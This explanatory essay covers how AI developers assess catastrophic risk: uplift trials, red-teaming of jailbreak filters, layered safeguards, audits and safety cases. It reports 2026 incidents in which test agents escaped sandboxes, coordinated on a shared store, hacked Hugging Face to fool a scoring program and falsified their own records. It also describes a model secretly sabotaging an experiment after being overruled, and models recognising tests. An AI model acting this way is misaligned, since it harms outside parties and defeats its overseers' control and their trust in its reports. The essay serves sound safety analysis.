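Suppose five companies offer equally helpful chatbots without filters, and together they raise the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point. If one company adds a perfect filter, attackers use the other four, and the chance falls by perhaps 0.01 points. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is tiny. But the five marginal risks add up to only 0.05 points, while perfect filters at all five companies would remove the full percentage point.

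A developer mostly needs evidence about its own models and safeguards to show that its absolute risk is low. To show that its marginal risk is low, it needs evidence about its competitors' models, how well their safeguards work, and whether attackers would switch, and it usually knows far less about these things. Marginal risk also changes with the market. Once the other four companies have good filters, all the attackers go to the fifth company's unfiltered chatbot, and its marginal risk is high.

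The baseline for the comparison also matters. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. If each model were compared with its immediate predecessor, small increases could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

Anthropic argues for considering marginal risk because, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and included a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. The current version still requires Anthropic to assess the absolute risk from each threat and to admit when it is significant. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's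 Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and needs the time to make a strong argument, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs the time to match them.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than that competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The last condition may be easy to meet, because the competitor's release will already have raised that risk. The requirement to remain more protective does more to prevent a race to the bottom, though it ties OpenAI's standard to a less careful company's.

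### Who has to prove what

When evidence is thin, the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. The earlier estimate ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and the tolerable risk was 1 in 10,000. If a critic has to prove that the model is too dangerous, the critic will fail, because the true risk may be a hundred times lower than the limit, and the model will be released. If the developer has to prove that it is safe enough, the developer will fail too, because under the same estimate the risk may be a hundred times higher than the limit, and the model will be held back.

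OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with a model called Astra. After a few days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. Those test results would not have triggered either step under a rule that required proof that Astra was Critical. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that the model was Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

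OpenAI had accepted the burden of proof, but it also decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra two days later. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model. Other safeguards backed up those refusals, but OpenAI did not say what level of risk would have been too high, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

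There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They have the model, the logs and the money for tests, while most of the people at risk have none of these and never agreed to the danger. If critics had to prove harm, a developer could protect itself by not looking for any. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also admits that it will be difficult to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

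The best reason to put the burden of proof on those who allege danger is that nobody can prove a general-purpose system will never contribute to any catastrophe, so a strict demand for proof of safety amounts to a ban. Biologists and drug developers are certainly harmed when a filter blocks their work, and they can fairly ask for more justification than a frightening story. Making critics specify a threat model also gives everyone a claim to check. If officials can reject any argument as insufficient, they have great power over which companies may compete, and the largest companies can best afford to keep submitting new ones.

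The burden of proof can also be split into two stages. OpenAI tracks a danger only if someone can identify a plausible route to severe harm, the relevant ability is measurable, AI makes something newly possible, and the damage would be immediate or irreversible. The company must then show that its safeguards are sufficient. These criteria seem a reasonable way to exclude idle speculation, but they also exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. Collman and colleagues made a similar complaint about Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. They thought good evidence of low risk would have justified the omission, but a lack of understanding did not.

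## Testing a safeguard when the real failure cannot be observed

A developer that has decided what its safeguard must achieve has no real attack to test it on, but it can test steps of the threat model one at a time by substituting something observable. Volunteers with no laboratory experience can stand in for a terrorist, a harmless virus can stand in for a dangerous one, and hackers competing for a prize can stand in for someone determined to get past the filters. How much such a test shows depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real thing. Some parts of the threat model, such as the number of people who would like to start a pandemic, have no substitute.

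### Testing whether the model would help an attacker

The easiest tests to run are exam questions. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so low scores used to be good evidence of safety. But according to Epoch AI, a research group, most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to be very informative. Anthropic already considered one virology test saturated when it assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because an earlier Claude model had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. An online commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated too. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could use the model's knowledge to make a weapon, but it removes an easy reason for ruling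 that out.

Uplift trials come closer to the threat because they measure what people can do with the model. In Anthropic's planning trial, the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% and the internet-only group averaged 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, all outside contractors. The consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a list of the key steps in acquiring a weapon.

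Above its 2.8-times threshold, Anthropic had set a second limit of five times, at which the model would add significant risk. Such limits are hard to apply with groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9 instead of 2.53, which is over the lower limit. With the internet group at 25%, the uplift could not have reached the upper limit, because even perfect plans from every Claude user would have given an uplift of only four.

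A score of 63% also does not mean that a plan has a 63% chance of success, because the plan can still contain an error that would ruin the whole project. Every plan in the trial contained such an error.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the test into a laboratory. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged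 their samples did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people finished for the trial to detect much, so this null result does not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to more than doubling them.

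Other measures hint that the models helped a little. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, a fivefold gain on a typical task looks unlikely for those models and users. This was informative because experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without would complete the core tasks.

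The trial differed from a real weapons project in ways that could make its results overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or join the separate tasks into one project, so real attackers would have a harder time. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with access to a model never uploaded a photograph to it. A determined attacker could work longer hours and learn to use the model better.

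Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. This was another cause of the null result, which many people had taken as a sign that tacit knowledge was protecting the world from novices. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, only 29 ended up using the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have matched that rate even with good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result may greatly understate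 what a novice could do now.

Two other sources cast doubt on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people that found no uplift, but in which the people with only the internet did surprisingly well. The pilot was tiny and its tasks were basic, but it suggests that a trial can show no uplift because novices can manage without a model, which is not reassuring.

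Large trials also go out of date quickly. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million. The researcher proposes repeating such studies about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This would work only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model. The trial also tested only novices. Measuring how much a model helps a team of experts design a new weapon would be far harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no standard protocol to grade them against.

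Even a perfect trial would not show how much uplift in the laboratory changes the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, but this is an informed opinion that no experiment can check.

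### Testing whether the filters would stop them

Red-teaming assumes the model can give harmful help and tests how hard that help is to get. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of the filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests, and it is much easier to make a filter robust if it is allowed to do that.

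Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts worked 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But attackers can try again, so their overall chance of success is higher than 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker who made 16 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through. Getting one answer is still much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on every question.

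In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the filters for a week. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. On the last two, four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told contestants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could notice repeated attempts and fix the weakness. But a real attacker isn't limited to a week and can wait for a more skilled person to publish a jailbreak.

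The next generation of filters did better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. The new filters refused just 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. But 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement, because the 2025 prototype had survived more than 3,000. The paper's comparison between systems is more informative, because red-teamers found weaknesses more slowly in this system than in any other that the team tested.

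Safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around them, have done worse. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites developers' own figures, which show that skilled attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of working.

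### Turning red-team hours into expected harm

Suppose a red team needs 200 hours to get the answers an attacker would want. A developer still has to work out whether that is enough to make the model safe to release. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They consider novices who work alone with less than $30,000, and count someone as making an attempt only after more than two weeks of effort.

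Experts first write a set of requests representing what a novice attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each red-teamer gets through over time. Clymer and colleagues want these red-teamers to be more skilled than the novices they represent, to have access to the same black markets, and to own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The developer then adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures by trying to get around the identity checks. The result is E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

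Experts also estimate how an attacker's chance of success would grow with time if the model had no safeguards. If the attacker makes Q useful requests a day, r requests represent r/Q days of work. The safeguards add E(r) days, so the attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards do not block anyone permanently. They delay attackers, and some attackers give up before they succeed. The expected harm per year is:

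a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist. The developer calculates the harm once for the guarded model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

In a hypothetical case, the attacker spends a day getting past the safeguards for each day of useful work. The work then takes twice as long, so the attacker's chance of success after six months with the guarded model is the same as after three months with the unguarded one.

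| How long the attacker persists | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | 0.45% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

If there is one attempt a year and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 45 a year without the model, 310 with the unguarded model and 90 with the guarded one. The safeguards therefore reduce the expected deaths added by the model from 265 a year to 45. Whether 45 added deaths a year is acceptable depends on the limit the developer set beforehand.

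If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls to almost zero and the expected deaths climb towards 310, but gradually, because attackers still need months to do the work. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk did not cross the developer's limit until three months after the jailbreak appeared. A developer that always fixes its safeguards or restricts access within a month would therefore stay under the limit. This would not work for threats that take only days to carry out, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

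They list six assumptions behind the calculation and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic figures. The weakest assumption is that the model affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A chatbot might also encourage someone who would otherwise never have tried, or help make the weapon deadlier, and red-team hours would not measure either effect.

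The calculation also depends heavily on figures that red-teaming cannot measure. If all the attackers in the example were willing to persist for a year, the guarded model would add 200 expected deaths a year instead of 45, even with the same red-team results. Nobody has good data on how long would-be bioterrorists persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and it is probably most useful for showing a developer which guesses matter most.

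### How layers of safeguards combine

Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it and monitor accounts, hoping that one safeguard will catch what another misses.

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If half of each filter's misses instead come from a shared weakness, such as a type of disguise that neither detects, that weakness alone lets 5% of attacks past both. If the remaining misses are independent, they add about 0.3%, for a total of about 5.3%. If the filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the total is 10%.

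A third filter with the same weakness would reduce the total let through only from 5.3% to 5.0%, whereas three independent filters would let through 0.1%.

Safeguards that look different can fail for the same reason. The system that Clymer and colleagues describe bans users for making requests that its filters flag, so an attack that the filters don't flag won't lead to a ban either. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single switch could turn off both the filters and the logs.

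A developer can measure the overlap by running the layers together and checking how many of the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the second. In the example with a shared weakness, the second filter misses 10% of all attacks but about 53% of those that get past the first. Testing each filter separately would not reveal the 53% figure.

### Testing whether an audit would notice

Filters protect against people who misuse a model. To guard against a model with harmful goals of its own, developers audit it before release by questioning it, watching it work and examining its internal activity. If the audit finds nothing, the developer needs to know whether the auditors would have noticed harmful goals had the model had any.

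One way to test a safeguard such as an audit is to train some models to misbehave on purpose, for example by giving them a secret goal and teaching them to hide it. The developer mixes these with normal models and hands them all to auditors who don't know which are which. If the auditors catch 16 of 20 models with secret goals, their measured detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

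The larger problem is that developers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. A goal trained into a model deliberately may leave clearer traces than one that emerged by accident over months of training. If so, auditors would be worse at finding the accidental kind. The exercise also cannot show how often real models develop harmful goals.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also mislead if the model realises it is being audited. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation, run 20 times with each of 12 models, in which an AI agent at a research laboratory had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs while presenting the work as normal. In 12 runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash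 wrote this in 5 runs, and no model from another company did so in more than 2.

Gemini sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, which is too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected what it did. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that would provoke bad behaviour, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can't be used to rank the models fairly or to estimate how often they would behave this way in real use.

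In principle, recognising a test could bias the result in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in real use in order to pass, which would make it look safer than it is. It may also behave worse if it treats the situation as fiction in which nobody gets hurt. Researchers can set aside the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, as Lynch and colleagues did when choosing their main examples, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

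Tests of bioweapon filters are less vulnerable to this problem, since a red-teamer can send the same messages an attacker would. The problem still applies in part, because the model behind the filters also refuses some requests itself. Clymer and colleagues claim, as part of their argument, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of their evidence in 2025 was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would have to establish this again for each more capable model, using tests that the model might recognise.

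## Using smaller incidents and near misses as evidence

Real incidents can supply evidence that planned tests can't, because nobody decided in advance how they would unfold. A catastrophe usually happens only when several barriers fail, so incidents in which only some of them fail should be much more common. Safety engineers call these near misses precursors. They can count precursors even if the catastrophe has never happened, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them to estimate the risk of reactor accidents since 1979.

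### How nuclear engineers count near misses

In 1978, a committee that had reviewed the 1975 reactor study recommended that the NRC analyse precursors with that study's methods. The Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, as Sattison recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004).

American nuclear plants are legally required to report failures of their safety functions. Analysts screen the reports and estimate how likely each of the more serious events was to lead to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. In a hypothetical example, a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. Core damage would require both backup generators to fail (a 1 in 1,000 chance) and the staff then to fail to restore power in time (a 1 in 10 chance), so the power cut scores 1 in 10,000. If one generator was already broken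 that day and the other had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, the same power cut would score 1 in 500.

When equipment is broken but nothing else goes wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

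How long a fault lasts can matter more than how alarming it looks. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant closed the wrong valve while the backup system was out for maintenance. This left the reactor without one of its ways of removing heat, but the operator reopened the valve four minutes later and the event did not count as a precursor. A relief valve at the South Texas plant that may have been out of order for a year did count, with a preliminary score of 3 in a million. Both cases come from the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Of the 165 event reports that year, nine described precursors, and an inspection uncovered a tenth.

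Adding up the scores gives the number of accidents to expect. For its first report, the programme reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have such an accident about every four years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 14 times lower, partly because the industry had made some systems more reliable and added protective features.

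Suppose an industry has five near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe. The risk of a catastrophe is then about 5 × 0.001, or 0.5% a year. This estimate is far more informative than a few years without a catastrophe.

But the answer depends on how accurate the 1 in 1,000 figure is. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the risk is about 5% a year, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the risk is 0.005%. The count of near misses is a smaller source of error. If they occur at random, five in one year suggests a long-run average of roughly 1.6 to 12 a year.

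Nuclear engineers can defend their conditional probabilities with the same component records they use to estimate core-damage frequency. But the sum of those probabilities leaves out any route to core damage that doesn't include an event somebody would report.

### The break-outs of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given one looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. They also found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet, and from there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI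 models and datasets.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. OpenAI first said publicly that the models had been trying to get the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

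Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small in scale. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the records, they were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people.

Smaller incidents preceded the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes in May, and some had reached the internet. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents began getting out through a different flaw the next day.

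After the July 5 discovery, a precursor analyst would have asked what else had to go wrong before agents could attack another company. The answer was one more unknown flaw in software that had already proved vulnerable. That would have been a good reason to keep the tests switched off, even though nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed.

Models at other companies also broke out of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach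 caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a separate case at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### Which steps towards loss of control occurred

Months before these disclosures, METR had assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitored them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

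The summer's incidents support the first part of that conclusion. In the table, a simple threat model for loss of control has seven steps.

| Step | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue something their developer does not want | Happened: agents tried to cheat on a test by attacking another company |
| They escape containment | Happened at OpenAI; in Anthropic's four cases, the internet connection was already open |
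| They cooperate without permission | Happened at OpenAI on a large scale |
| They take over outside computers | Happened at Hugging Face |
| They avoid detection | Partly: OpenAI took 11 days to notice the July break-out, but there was little sign that agents were hiding from people |
| They keep running after people try to stop them | Not shown: OpenAI had shut down the main model and its close relatives by the end of July |
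| They gain enough power to prevent people from regaining control | Not shown |

The last two steps separate an expensive security breach from a catastrophe. The incidents also don't show that any model sought power for its own sake. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

It isn't clear how to count these events in the NRC's formula. The Hugging Face attack could be one near miss, several if the events of May and June count separately, or 700 if every participating agent counts. If each near miss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, one would imply a risk of 0.1%, while 700 independent ones would imply about 50%. The agents were copying each other's methods, so these were not 700 independent events, but counting them as one ignores how far the behaviour spread.

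The conditional probability is even harder to estimate. No one has records of how often escaped agents go on to resist a shutdown, so the 1 in 1,000 would be a guess. The probability also changes with each new model, because a more capable model that escaped in the same way might get further. A reactor's generators, by contrast, are about as reliable from one year to the next.

Near misses are more useful for finding mistakes in a threat model. Sattison points out that a risk model may be inadequate if analysts observe a noteworthy event that doesn't fit in it. If a developer had assumed its sandboxed agents would act separately, its threat model would have had no place for a message board with 1,200 users. The developer might also have treated the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet as independent, when flaws in one software store could defeat both.

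Developers can also test safeguards on records of real incidents. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on records of the Hugging Face attack, and in preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is better evidence than a test on an invented scenario, but the agents in the attack were not trying to evade that reviewer, and more cautious agents might try to.

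### What the incidents changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually resumed the work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, also disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while OpenAI tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI slowed down because of the breach and because of evidence that Astra might be a Critical model.

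The new containment rules require stronger sandboxes and several barriers between risky work and the internet, so that compromising one service does not allow an escape. Automated monitors now check all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors find something concerning. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test after the June 27 alert, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

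Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. That is a lot for a safeguard against loss of control, and it would have been harder to justify in June, when the case for it rested on hypothetical scenarios. The monitors rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which Fortune (2026) notes is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals.

The August rules did not prevent another escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether. Frontier training now has no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

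The September escape is evidence about the safeguards as well as the models. It shows that the August containment still had at least one flaw, which is a reason to back it up with monitoring and a fast shutdown.

### Reasons to doubt the evidence

One objection is that the incidents happened in tests designed to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that customers' models have and let some agents work for far longer than its products allow. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products, and the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100.

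This objection is a good reason not to apply the rate seen in the tests to ordinary customers. However, customers may run more than 100 times as many agents as a test does, which could cancel out the improvement, though most customers set easier tasks. The objection also does little to weaken the case for safeguards for research environments, because Hugging Face is a real company and a threat that begins inside an AI developer could start in the test environment.

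Selective disclosure is a more serious problem. The NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, and penalties for failing to report are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". AI developers have much more control over what outsiders learn. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had disclosed the July intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of all such incidents, citing an employee's reported remark that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.

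Outside reviews only partly solve this. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood researchers to dates that excluded the incidents in May, and it could redact non-public information. In METR's earlier assessment, any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also acknowledges that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

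Missing reports can badly distort a precursor estimate because a few events often account for most of the risk. Two of the 74 nuclear precursors from 2015 to 2024 made up about 65% of the total estimated risk. AI developers have the most reason to conceal their most serious near misses, so the missing reports could be the ones that affect the estimate most.

A rise in reports may also reflect better detection. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year and notices and reports 20 of them. If better safeguards then halve the number of incidents and new monitoring catches 80% of those that remain, the developer will report 40, twice as many as before.

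Changes in what counts as an incident also make trends harder to interpret. In 1987, the nuclear programme identified 63 precursors, but only 33 met its new 1 in a million threshold. Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports because its methods had changed so much. A developer can avoid part of this problem by applying the same detector to old and new records. OpenAI did this with a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. It found that the model being trained probed its surroundings without authorisation more often as training went on, an increase that better detection cannot explain.

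Finally, incidents can draw attention to whatever has just gone wrong. Sattison thinks the urgency after Three Mile Island focused the precursor programme on too narrow a range of issues. OpenAI's repairs on July 5 and 6 fixed the flaws that agents had already used, but not the one they used next.

Some of the failures that safety measures are meant to prevent may never produce a visible near miss. A novice planning a biological attack would leave no trail of hacked companies, and a model that was good at concealment might cause fewer recorded incidents as it became more dangerous. A developer that allocated its whole safety budget according to its incident log would spend almost nothing on either threat.

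## Building the argument: how a safety case is put together

A developer that has run uplift trials, paid red-teamers and logged its near misses still has to explain why the results together show that its model is safe enough to release. It can do so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers wrote safety cases for decades before AI developers took an interest in them.

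Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and its nuclear operators have to justify the safety of each plant to the regulator in writing. Offshore oil companies had to do the same after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988. Until then, regulations had largely specified which equipment and procedures operators had to use. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator should instead identify the major hazards on its own platform and show that it had controlled them. The Ministry of Defence similarly asks its suppliers for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that equipment is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

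A new platform has no accident record, but its engineers can calculate how much gas a leak would release, how violently it would explode and whether a given wall would hold. A long record can even hinder such analysis. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because Nimrods had been flying for 30 years.

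Buhl and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most advanced AI systems should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They consider a system safe enough if it does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable before the argument can begin.

### The parts of a safety case

The objective of a safety case is the level of safety the system has to reach, and the scope is the users, uses and dates the case covers. The developer makes claims, supports each with evidence, and gives an argument that the claims together show the system meets the objective. It also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail.

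A small safety case for a chatbot's bioweapon filters might start with the made-up objective used earlier, that the model should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic. The case could cover one version of the model, used over the next six months by people with a science degree but no weapons training. State weapons programmes and thieves who copy the model would need separate cases.

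The argument could run as follows. An attacker needs the model's help for months, but the filters restrict that help to a week at most. A week's help raises the attacker's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000. If at most five attackers try each year, the model adds at most 5 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 20,000, to the yearly chance of a successful attack, which is half the limit.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
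|---|---|---|
| The filters run wherever the model does | Automatic checks and logs from every platform | A setting turns them off on one platform |
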